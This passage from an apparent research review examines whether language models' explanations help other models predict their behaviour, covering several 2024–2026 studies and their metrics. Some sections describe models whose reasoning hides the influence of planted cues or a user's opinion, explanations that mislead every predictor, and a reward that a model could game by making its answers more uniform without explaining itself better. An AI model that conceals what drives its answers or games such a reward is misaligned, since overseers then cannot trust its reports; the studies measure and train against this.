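| A car accident | −1.19 | 0.32 | −0.38 |
| Acute respiratory distress syndrome | 1.48 | 1.20 | 1.78 |
| Quite low (the child's chance of survival) | −2.35 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Minimal and reversible (the effect on the group) | −0.72 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The contributions add up to about 1.17, which the formula converts to a 76 percent probability of treating the child.

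GPT-4 received one of two explanations of this teacher. The precise one gave the weights and the scores of all the training phrases, and worked through each example as in the table. The vague one ranked the five blanks by importance and, for each blank, gave the phrases that pointed most strongly to no and to yes, such as "seventy people" and "five people". Neither explanation gave scores for phrases that appeared only in the test.

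| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.54 |
| Average of the training answers | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, vague explanation | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, precise explanation | 0.16 |

Both explanations helped a great deal, so GPT-4 can apply an explanation in its prompt to new phrases. Even the precise explanation did not bring the error close to zero, and bad arithmetic may cause part of the remaining error. In an example from Mills and colleagues, GPT-4 calculates a sum of −1.24 and converts it to a probability of 0.775. The correct probability is 0.22, and 0.775 corresponds to +1.24.

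This control differs from the main experiment in two ways that favour explanations. GPT-4 began with an error of 0.54, worse than always giving the average answer, so it had much more room to improve than with the real teachers. The explanations also described the teacher's whole rule, whereas a rationale or a list of words describes a single decision. The control therefore shows that GPT-4 can apply a written-out rule, but it does not test whether GPT-4 can work out a rule from true explanations of ten separate decisions.

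### Ten human labellers

Mills and colleagues also gave the task to ten college-educated people, who each worked on it for 40 hours. They made 1,848 predictions about Flan-Alpaca on 375 questions from five of the topics. Like GPT-4, they saw ten similar questions with the teacher's probabilities, along with one of the four kinds of explanation or no explanation.

Averaged over the five topics, no type of explanation clearly helped people either, since the error bar for each type overlapped with the error bar for no explanations. This agrees with the GPT-4 result, but it is weak evidence that explanations have no effect, because each condition had only about 370 predictions and error bars can overlap even when there is a real difference.

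On hiring decisions, rationales and lists of important words helped people but not GPT-4, whose error was already 0.02 without explanations, which left almost no room for improvement. GPT-4 also predicted the teacher better than people did on nearly every topic and with nearly every kind of explanation. Mills and colleagues conclude that when their benchmark and a human study disagree, the benchmark is more likely to have missed a real effect than to have found a false one.

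### Why the explanations did not help

Perhaps the explanations contained little that a student could use. The word lists often consisted of words from the question such as "would" and "choose", punctuation, and fragments of words, and they lost the original word order. Hong and Roth later found that attributions written out as text helped a predictor most when they were based on whole sentences.

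The rationales were readable but no more specific. In one question, a scientist has to decide whether to delay a life-saving medicine that would harm the environment. In its rationale, Vicuna said that a language model cannot make ethical decisions, listed considerations on both sides, and concluded that the decision depends on the scientist's values. A student cannot tell from this rationale which changes to the scenario would change Vicuna's answer. In the examples of GPT-4's reasoning that Mills and colleagues print, GPT-4 never refers to the explanations.

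The teachers may also have been too weak to explain themselves. Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna are very small by 2026 standards, and Mayne and colleagues have since found that explanations written by newer models help predict those models in tests that use a single explanation. But only the rationales depended on the teacher's ability to write. The other three kinds of explanation came from fixed procedures and did not help either.

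The ten examples may also have been enough by themselves, as in the loan model, where a perfect explanation helps less as the student sees more decisions. The researchers chose the ten questions most similar to the test question, which are the most useful ones a student could have. On some topics, such as Flan-Alpaca's hiring decisions, this is clearly part of the reason. It cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-4's estimates without explanations were still off by an average of 0.15 for Flan-Alpaca and 0.12 for Vicuna, and a sufficiently good explanation could have reduced those errors.

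Results with a weaker student fit a combination of these accounts. On three topics, GPT-3.5's error in predicting Vicuna fell from 0.15 without explanations to 0.12 with Vicuna's rationales, while GPT-4's error was 0.09 without explanations. The rationales may therefore have contained some useful information, but only information that GPT-4 could already get from the examples or from what it had learned about language models. Varying the number of examples, as Pruthi and colleagues did with fine-tuned students, could show whether explanations help GPT-4 when it has only one or two examples.

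### Explanations made of concepts

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues tested explanations that describe the teacher's internal activity. The teachers were text classifiers, such as one that names a person's occupation from a short biography. A concept is a pattern of activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer, and the researchers described each concept by the five words that activate it most. For one concept, these were "nurses", "nurse", "nursing", "emergency" and "obstetrics". The explanation listed the concepts that mattered for each class, with signs from "− −" to "+ +" showing how strongly each concept counted against or for the class.

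The student was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt contained an explanation of each class and 20 texts with the teacher's predictions, and it was tested on 20 new texts. Some prompts also included explanations of the individual predictions, and others left out the 20 examples. The teacher was wrong on half of the texts.

Using a language model as the student let Poché and colleagues compare many methods. They ran more than 24,000 prompts for about $7, whereas each labeller in ALMANACS cost $320 for a week's work. They cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), which repeated a user study with language models in place of the participants, as evidence that results from language models tend to agree with those from people. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would rank the concept methods in the same order.

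The methods were compared pair by pair in identical settings and ranked by the number of pairs they won. The best method was non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each activity pattern by adding concepts together and never subtracting them. Sparse autoencoders, which use only a few concepts for each text, tied for second place with independent component analysis. Two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models from Google produced similar rankings when used in place of GPT-4o-mini.

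A ranking does not show how much the explanations helped. When the prompt contained the real class names, GPT-4o-mini did about equally well with and without explanations. The explanations clearly helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". They suggest that with real names, GPT-4o-mini ignored the concepts and classified the texts itself.

A 2026 replication by Poché and colleagues supports this account. They tested four newer language models as students on six datasets. With real class names, concept explanations produced the small gains mentioned earlier for three of the students, typically one to three points, while rationales did not reliably help any of the four. Without examples, all the students judged the sentiment of IMDb film reviews correctly more than 90 percent of the time, but they agreed with the teacher only about half the time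 because it was wrong on half of the reviews. Instructing the students to reproduce the teacher's output even when they disagreed with it generally made their predictions worse.

The quality of the concepts also seemed to make little difference to the students' scores. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. Students scored 71.2 percent with either method. Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a student's own judgement predicts the teacher's answer poorly.

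Hiding the class names does not solve the problem, because the explanations can leak them. With hidden names, the earlier explanation that only names the predicted class scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation, compared with 11.6 points higher for the best real method, a sparse autoencoder. All of the apparent benefit of the concepts could therefore have come from decoding the labels. Some of it also came from an uneven comparison, since in one of the three prompt types the student without explanations had no examples either and could only guess.

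The same objection does not apply to ALMANACS, because its questions have no right answer for the student to fall back on and no hidden labels to decode. Its null result is therefore better evidence than the small gains with real class names in *ConSim* that common explanations do not help in-context students. Neither experiment used a student as capable as the best models of 2026, and the 2026 replication used only students with up to 15 billion parameters that did not reason before answering.

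### Learning from a record without explanations

A student can also rely on what it expects of language models in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how much one model can learn about another from a record of the other's behaviour. They ran twelve model configurations through nine behavioural tests, each with many conditions. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each school or university subject.

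An analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, read a model's rates in some conditions and predicted its rates in others. The correlation between the predicted and actual rates averaged 0.28 or 0.30, depending on the set-up. A forecast that used only the average rates of the other models reached 0.53. This forecast had an advantage, because it used measurements from the same conditions that the analyst had to predict, but its result still shows that a prediction can be fairly accurate without containing anything specific to the model.

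Similarity between the models did not by itself determine how well the analyst did. Its correlations were highest, at 0.66 and 0.68, on a test of whether models lie under pressure. They were only 0.19 and 0.12 on a test of capability, although Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the measurable variation on that test was specific to each model. The analyst also did poorly on the three tests where models differed most, one of demographic bias and two of whether agents follow a company's policies, with correlations from −0.12 to 0.22. The analyst had no explanations, so the experiment does not measure a teaching gain. Tests like these three would be a good place to look for one, because a student cannot do well on them by assuming that the teacher behaves like other models.

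## Reading one explanation compared with being trained on many

In ALMANACS, no kind of explanation reliably helped a language model that had already read ten of the teacher's answers. Explanations look more useful when the predictor has seen only one answer and reads the explanation of it. The strongest evidence is a study that Mayne and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Its 18 teachers included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the best models at the end of 2025.

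### Follow-up questions from real records

Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven datasets. Six are tables of records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. A template turns each record into a short description, for example of a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol. The teacher then chooses between two possible answers to a question, such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its choice.

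For the six tables, the follow-up question is another real record that differs from the original in at most two features. Earlier experiments inserted random words into questions or asked a language model to write the follow-ups, and Mayne and colleagues object that this often produces irrelevant or incoherent questions. A follow-up can also differ too much from the original question for the explanation to help. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a predictor also needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't give.

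The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset. Five language models predicted the teacher's answer to every follow-up question, first from the original question and the teacher's answer, then with the teacher's explanation added. The predictors always had the full description of both cases, so an explanation could not help them by supplying missing facts about the patient.

### Normalised simulatability gain

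The main score is the gain divided by the largest gain possible, as in the loan example. Mayne and colleagues call it the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictors' simulation accuracy with and without explanations. When the teacher was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the predictors were right 70.37 percent of the time without explanations and 81.19 percent with them, a gain of 10.82 points. The largest possible gain was 100 − 70.37 = 29.63 points, so NSG is 10.82 / 29.63, or 36.5 percent.

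Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain can change which of two teachers ranks higher. Explanations from Qwen 3 8B added 8.1 points and those from Gemini 3 Flash added 7.8. But the predictors already predicted Gemini better without explanations, which left less room for improvement, so Gemini's NSG is higher, at 30.8 percent compared with 29.2 for Qwen.

The table gives results for seven of the 18 teachers, in percent except for the gain, which is in points. The last column is the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

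| Teacher | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
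| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 | 5.8 |

The gain was positive for all 18 teachers and ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. Within the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with every increase in size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed no such trend, and giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

NSG cannot reach 100 percent when the teacher gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit for two teachers by sampling many answers to each follow-up question and calculating how well a predictor would do if it always guessed the most common one. The limit was 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B, whose explanations had an NSG a little under half of that, and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

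The gain also depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points from explanations, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5. Normalising does not remove the difference, because these figures correspond to an NSG of 33 to 36 percent for the weaker predictors and about 23 percent for the stronger two. (The stronger two made only about a sixth as many predictions in this comparison, so the questions may not have been equally hard.)

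One reason is that the weaker predictors tended to expect the teacher to change its answer when it did not. Without explanations, the open model gpt-oss-20b made this mistake on 35 percent of the follow-ups where the teacher's answer stayed the same. With explanations, it did so on 18 percent. Gemini 3 Flash made the mistake on only 17 percent even without explanations. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting this tendency, which is weaker in better predictors.

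### Explanations that mislead every predictor

For 5 to 15 percent of explanations, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one Moral Machines dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way on this question.

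Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading, but they count an explanation even if no predictor was right without it. Some may have failed to correct a wrong guess rather than caused one.

The teachers did not seem to be hiding their use of sensitive features. On the income task, explanations were no more likely to mislead everyone when the follow-up changed a person's race, sex or age. On the breast cancer task, they were 1.8 times as likely to do so when the follow-up changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy.

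NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8 percent on the diabetes data and 6.0 percent on Moral Machines. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on Moral Machines was −30.4 percent, so its explanations of moral choices made the predictors considerably worse.

### Explanations from another model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it doesn't describe the teacher. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG, in percent, for the three strongest models in each family.

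| Teacher's family | Teacher's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

The teacher's own explanations improved predictions more than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. All five differences are statistically significant but small. The other model's explanations gave 88 to 95 percent of the improvement that the teacher's own gave. Without explanations, the predictors were wrong a little under 30 percent of the time, so the advantage is roughly 0.5 to 1.2 points of simulation accuracy.

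Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest this could be because a model can observe and report its own reasoning, or because it learned facts about its own behaviour during training.

A later experiment suggests that outside models can learn such facts too. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each was trained on data about itself and, in a separate run, on data about the other. After the same training, the outside model predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The outside models in the study by Mayne and colleagues had seen none of the teacher's answers and were only explaining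 their own, so their small disadvantage might disappear if they could learn from the teacher's answers first.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran a harder single-explanation test, using unexpected behaviour they found mostly in real conversations. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a programming function. The function returns values from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

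The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and had to judge whether an edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, including the natural language autoencoders discussed earlier. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. A language model that checked the autoencoders' output found an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour.

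A record with about ten features is a much easier subject for an explanation, because the possible causes are already listed. The gains that Mayne and colleagues found may therefore be larger than they would be in open-ended conversations.

### The same explanations for a reader and a trained student

Hong and Roth tested the same explanations on a reader and on a trained student. The reader, GPT-5 mini, saw a single explanation and predicted the teacher's answer to a follow-up question. The student, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on many of the teacher's answers and explanations.

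The teachers were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Each of the 1,204 follow-ups is another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth compared the teachers' post-hoc rationales and chains of thought with four kinds of explanation based on attributions:

- Sentence: a template that quotes the most important sentence in the passage. An attribution method called MExGen chose it by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the teacher's answer.
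- Word: a template that names the most important word in that sentence.
- Sentence and word: a template with both.
- Rewritten: a fluent sentence that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same attributions.

The student writes out an answer and an explanation for each question. Its training loss has two parts:

L_answer = −(sum of log p(word) over the words of the answer)

L_explanation = −(sum of log p(word) over the words of the explanation)

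L = L_answer + λ · L_explanation

Here p(word) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next word, given the question, the passage and all the words before it. Strictly, the sums run over tokens, which are words or parts of words. Setting λ to 0 gives the student trained without explanations. This student still writes something in the explanation field, but its training doesn't affect what it writes there. Setting λ above 0 trains the student to reproduce the teacher's explanation as well.

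Because each loss is summed over words, long explanations can dominate the total. If the student gives every word a probability of 0.5, a two-word answer contributes 1.4 to the loss and a 30-word explanation contributes 20.8. Unless λ is small, training mostly teaches the student to imitate the explanation.

Both scores use exact match, the share of follow-up questions on which the prediction matches the teacher's answer, ignoring minor differences in form. The table gives the gain from explanations, in points, for two of the teachers.

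| Explanation | Llama, reader | Llama, student | Mistral, reader | Mistral, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | −1.0 | +8.1 | +0.1 |
| Word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Post-hoc rationale | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

Sentence attributions helped the reader a lot but did not help the student. The same happened with Qwen as the teacher, where they added 14.7 points for the reader and 0.2 for the student. Chain of thought helped both, but it helped Llama's student nearly five times as much as Mistral's. For Mistral's student, the post-hoc rationale worked slightly better than chain of thought, although it was far worse for the reader.

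Hong and Roth argue that the two scores measure different things, and support this by correlating the two sets of gains for each kind of explanation. The correlations are weak evidence because each uses only three teachers, with two closely related scores per teacher.

### What the reader could not see

A simpler difference between the reader and the student may explain much of the result for sentence attributions. The student always gets the passage, but the prompts that Hong and Roth print for the reader contain the two questions and the teacher's answer without the passage.

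Without the passage, the reader often has to guess. One follow-up asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reader answered 1890. The teacher's chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading this, the reader correctly predicted that the teacher would give no answer. It had learned something about the passage that anyone with the passage would already have known.

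A quoted sentence also gives the reader part of the passage. When Hong and Roth quoted a random sentence instead of the most important one, the reader's gain for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 4.5. So the choice of sentence matters, but perhaps only because a sentence that settles one question is more likely than a random one to help with another question about the same passage. The reader's average gain over the three teachers rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points when the explanation quoted three sentences instead of one. The student already has the whole passage, so it learns from the quotation only that the teacher relied on that sentence.

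The gain from sentence attributions also depends on which model is the reader. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the reader, the gain for Llama fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from chain of thought fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. A fairer comparison would also give the reader the passage. This would raise its accuracy without explanations and probably make the gain from quoting a sentence much smaller.

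The missing passage may also be part of the reason that chain of thought helped the reader so much more than post-hoc rationales did. The two were about equally long, averaging 31 and 26 words for Llama. Mayne and colleagues, whose predictors had all the facts, found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user helped more than their chain of thought. But the chain of thought averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, so predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant part.

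### How much of the gain is specific to the teacher

Hong and Roth also ran a swap test, in which the reader predicts one teacher after reading another model's chain of thought. They note that Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the reader was predicting Llama but an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two. This comparison also changes which teacher is being predicted, and the reader's gain for Mistral is lower whichever model supplies the reasoning. It is better to hold the predicted teacher fixed and change only the source of the reasoning, as in each row of this table, which gives the gains in points.

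| Teacher being predicted | Llama's reasoning | Mistral's reasoning | Qwen's reasoning | Own reasoning minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 | 1.3 |

Each teacher's own reasoning helped most, but the margin was only 1.3 to 3.1 points. This teacher-specific part is about 13 percent of the gain for Llama, 8 percent for Mistral and 6 percent for Qwen. Mayne and colleagues' swap gives a similar figure, 5 to 12 percent, with different models, questions and predictors.

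Hong and Roth's estimate could be too high. Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations only between models that had given the same answer, but Hong and Roth describe no such restriction. If Mistral and Llama answered a question differently, Mistral's reasoning would mislead a reader about Llama for that reason alone.

The swap can also make an explanation look less informative than it is. If two banks both approve loans on the basis of a steady job, a true explanation from one helps a student predict the other just as well. Swapping the explanations would make no difference to the student's accuracy, even though each one gives its own bank's entire rule. The swap test therefore measures how much an explanation reveals about what sets the teacher apart from similar models. Language models trained on much the same text may have a lot in common, so the test may understate how informative their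 explanations are.

### Whether the student learns to reason

The student may also gain from chain of thought because learning to write out its reasoning before it answers makes it better at the questions, which raises its agreement with teachers that are often right.

Whether this can happen depends on the order in which the student writes. Hong and Roth's notation puts the answer before the explanation. Each word a language model writes depends only on the words before it, so in this order the explanation cannot influence the answer at test time. Any gain must come from changes that training made to the student's weights, as in Pruthi and colleagues' multitask learning. For example, imitating the reasoning might make the student better at noticing that a passage does not contain the answer, which is a general skill for the task.

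However, when Hong and Roth prompted the teachers for a chain of thought, they asked for the reasoning first. If the students' training examples kept that order, the student trained on explanations would reason before answering. The student without explanations would have learned to answer with the teacher's reasoning already in front of it, but at test time it would have to write that reasoning itself without having been trained to. This would lower its score and make the gain too large. Training both students in each order would show whether the order affects the gain.

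An even more useful control would be the one suggested earlier, a student trained on another model's explanations. One student could learn from Llama's answers with Llama's reasoning, and a second from Llama's answers with Qwen's reasoning, using only questions on which the two models agreed. The difference in how well the two students predict Llama would be the part of the gain that depends on the explanations being Llama's own. Hong and Roth swapped explanations between models for the reader, but didn't train a student on the swapped ones.

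If the shares measured with the reader also held for the students, about 2 points of the 15.3-point gain for Llama's student would be specific to Llama. For Mistral's student it would be 0.3 of 3.3 points, or about three of the 1,204 questions, far too few to distinguish from chance. The shares may not carry over, since a student that trains on many explanations could pick up on habits that no single explanation shows. Because leaked answers cannot easily account for the student's gain, Hong and Roth take it as further evidence that chain of thought helps mainly through reasoning about the task, with a smaller part specific to the teacher. But a student that had only become better at reading passages would also gain, so the gain alone does not show whether any of it is specific to the teacher.

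### What training on many explanations measures

A single-explanation test scores each explanation separately, so it can pick out the 6 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's explanations that left every predictor wrong, whereas training a student on many explanations gives one score for the whole set.

In return, the student's gain is measured against a much better-informed baseline, because a student without explanations has studied many of the teacher's answers, while a reader without an explanation has seen only one. For example, Qwen 3 0.6B gave the same answer to almost every record in one dataset. An explanation that revealed this would raise a reader's score but not a student's, because the student would already have learned it from the answers.

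The student also has to apply what it learned to inputs that may be unlike any explained example. Explanations help most with inputs similar to the one they describe. The NSG of Qwen 3 32B's explanations fell steadily when Mayne and colleagues let the follow-up differ from the original in up to three or five features instead of one. Hong and Roth's student faced only a mild version of this problem, because its test questions were about the same passages as the explained ones.

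Finally, training exposes the student to the teacher's explanations and behaviour together. Someone who reads GPT-5.2's explanation about not taking active measures will expect it to stay on course whoever is in the way. A student trained on many such dilemmas also sees the ones in which GPT-5.2 swerves into the men, and can learn from those answers that gender matters, even if no explanation mentions it. With few examples, the explanations would probably make this student worse at predicting GPT-5.2 than one trained on answers alone, but with enough examples it could learn to ignore them, and the teaching gain would rise from below zero towards zero.

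## Training language models to explain themselves to a predictor

Mayne and colleagues and Hong and Roth tested rationales that models wrote when prompted. In 2026 several groups used similar tests to train models, rewarding a model when its explanation matched or predicted its behaviour. Fernandes and colleagues had done something similar with attributions, but their student learned from the explanations. In the newer work, the predictor is a language model that reads an explanation and makes a prediction without any further training.

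A language model could earn this reward by giving more uniform answers, which are easier to predict, without explaining itself any better. Experiments therefore have to test whether training changed the explanations, the behaviour or both.

### Reasoning that reveals what would change the answer

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model's chain of thought when it helps a predictor. Hase had tried to train better rationales in 2020, but only one of four changes in the leakage-adjusted score was significant. The main teacher in the 2026 paper was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and every question had two possible answers.

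Training uses pairs of questions, an original and an altered version. In some pairs, the original contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the altered version omits it. The six training cues made gpt-oss-120b switch its answer on 35 percent of questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In the other pairs, a language model rewrote the question, for instance to ask for the least instead of the most. Hase and Potts kept only rewrites on which the teacher and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer, so the predictor could not succeed by giving its own answer.

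Each round of training has four steps:

1. The teacher answers both questions, reasoning before each answer. For rewritten questions, it answers the original 16 times.
2. The predictor reads the original question, the teacher's reasoning and answer, and the altered question. It then predicts the teacher's answer to the altered question. The reasoning succeeds if the prediction is right.
3. Where no reasoning succeeded, the teacher rewrites its own reasoning, up to ten times, until the predictor is right. For pairs with cues, the instructions ask it to state openly that the cue influenced it.
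4. The teacher trains on the successful reasoning and away from the failed reasoning.

Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, the loss in the fourth step is

loss = −R · log p(successful reasoning and answer) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(failed reasoning and answer))

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning corrected or misled the predictor, compared with the prediction it made from the teacher's answer alone. The predictors were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.

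For pairs with cues, Hase and Potts report a score called G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers recognised × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)

A predictor that always assumes the cue had no effect scores 0, even though it is right most of the time. A predictor that recognises 16 percent of the influenced answers and raises no false alarms scores 40 percent, and one that recognises 64 percent scores 80 percent.

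Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. In one test question, a woman eats a donut that her husband was saving, and the user adds that they don't think it was a big deal. Before training, the teacher's reasoning described the act as minor and did not mention the user's opinion. After training, the reasoning stated that people would typically find the act unacceptable but that the answer would follow the user's view. From this, a predictor can tell what the teacher would have answered without the user's remark.

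On MMLU, training beat the best prompted reasoning by 25 points for Qwen3-235B and 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. The comparison is more convincing for Qwen3-235B, because its prompts included a definition of faithful reasoning and a description of the prediction test, which was fairly effective. For gpt-oss-120b, the researchers could only vary how much it reasoned, and more reasoning made little difference.

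The trained models also reported the influence of cues that were not in their training. Qwen3-235B's G-mean on such cues rose from 35 to 70 percent. But training helped little with cues against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect, for which the G-mean rose only from 53 to 57 percent.

### Whether the reasoning or the answers changed

To tell whether training improved the teacher's reasoning or only made the teacher more predictable, Hase and Potts ran a second predictor that saw the teacher's original answer but not its reasoning. A more predictable teacher helps both predictors, while better reasoning helps only the one that sees it.

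With cues, the second predictor's score stayed flat on all four datasets, so the gains came from the reasoning. With rewritten questions, the gains were much smaller, about 2 points of simulation accuracy, and their source varied by dataset. The advantage of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on sentence pairs and to 3.0 on questions about justice. On questions about everyday ethics and law, the second predictor also improved, so the teacher's answers had become more consistent. There was no gain on MMLU.

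The training data may be part of the reason. To keep the teacher's behaviour stable, Hase and Potts mixed in its own earlier answers to the altered questions. They did this for 80 percent of the pairs with cues but only 20 percent of the rewritten pairs, so the teacher's answers were freer to change on the rewritten pairs.

The gap between 35 points and 2 also reflects how much the reasoning has to convey. With a cue and two possible answers, the predictor only needs to know whether one sentence decided the answer. If it did, the teacher would have chosen the other option without it. The teacher's answer to a rewritten question can depend on anything it believes about the subject, and a short chain of thought rarely covers that. Hase and Potts found no transfer from one kind of pair to the other.

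### Rules a model writes about its own behaviour

In Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, the researchers chose which side to change. Their method gives the model two separate prompts. One is a concrete request, and the other asks how the model handles requests of that kind. The model sees neither answer while it writes the other. A scoring function φ is high when the explanation fits the behaviour, and training minimises the average of

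loss = −λ · φ · log p(behaviour) − (1 − λ) · φ · log p(explanation)

Training changes only the explanations when λ = 0, only the behaviour when λ = 1, and both when λ = 0.5. In each update, the method samples several explanations and scores each one against the model's most probable behaviour. It also samples several behaviours and scores each one against the model's most probable explanation.

The simplest test uses imaginary coins. A language model first trained on sequences of flips from 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and on correct statements of the bias for 50 of them. For another 40, Self-CTRL rewarded the model when its stated bias made its own flips likely. If the model produces seven heads in ten flips, their log-likelihood under a stated bias p is 7 · log(p) + 3 · log(1 − p), which is −6.1 for a stated bias of 0.7, −6.9 for 0.5 and −11.9 for 0.2. The reward therefore trains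 the model to state the bias of its own flips, without using the coin's true bias.

Pres and colleagues used the last ten coins only for testing. They measured the match between stated biases and the model's own flips with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for stating the average every time. On those ten coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

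In the second test, which concerned refusals, Llama-3.1-8B wrote short rules about what it would and would not generate for categories of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. No formula can score such a rule, so a jury of language models judged whether a response followed it, and φ was their average verdict. The jurors followed conflicting ethical theories, because such jurors would probably disagree about a vague rule and agree about a precise one.

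The researchers used an outside predictor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only after training. It predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's rule, and the two sets of predictions give the normalised simulatability gain (NSG). Gemini also wrote requests that the model should refuse according to the rule, and the researchers checked how many the model did refuse. The table also shows the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, that the model fulfilled.

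| Training | NSG | Model refused when its rule said it would | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9% | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations only | 81% | 92% | somewhat under 15% |
| Behaviour only | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |
| Both | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |

The rules the untrained model wrote when prompted did not help Gemini, but the rules it wrote after training helped a lot. Most of this gain must come from better rules, because a penalty kept the model's behaviour close to where it started. The behaviour still changed a little, with a small fall in harmful answers.

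Training only the behaviour made the model much safer but did not make its rules more informative. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests, 10 percent instead of 1 percent. The negative NSG may look worse than it is. If Gemini had predicted correctly 90 percent of the time without the rules, a drop of 3 points with them would give an NSG of −30 percent.

Two other baselines used the same training method, but one scored explanations without using the behaviour, and the other scored behaviour without using the explanation. Self-CTRL achieved a better combination of safety and NSG than either. On the requests that Gemini wrote, however, the behaviour baseline did slightly better than Self-CTRL's behaviour training, so training behaviour to match the model's own rule gave no advantage there.

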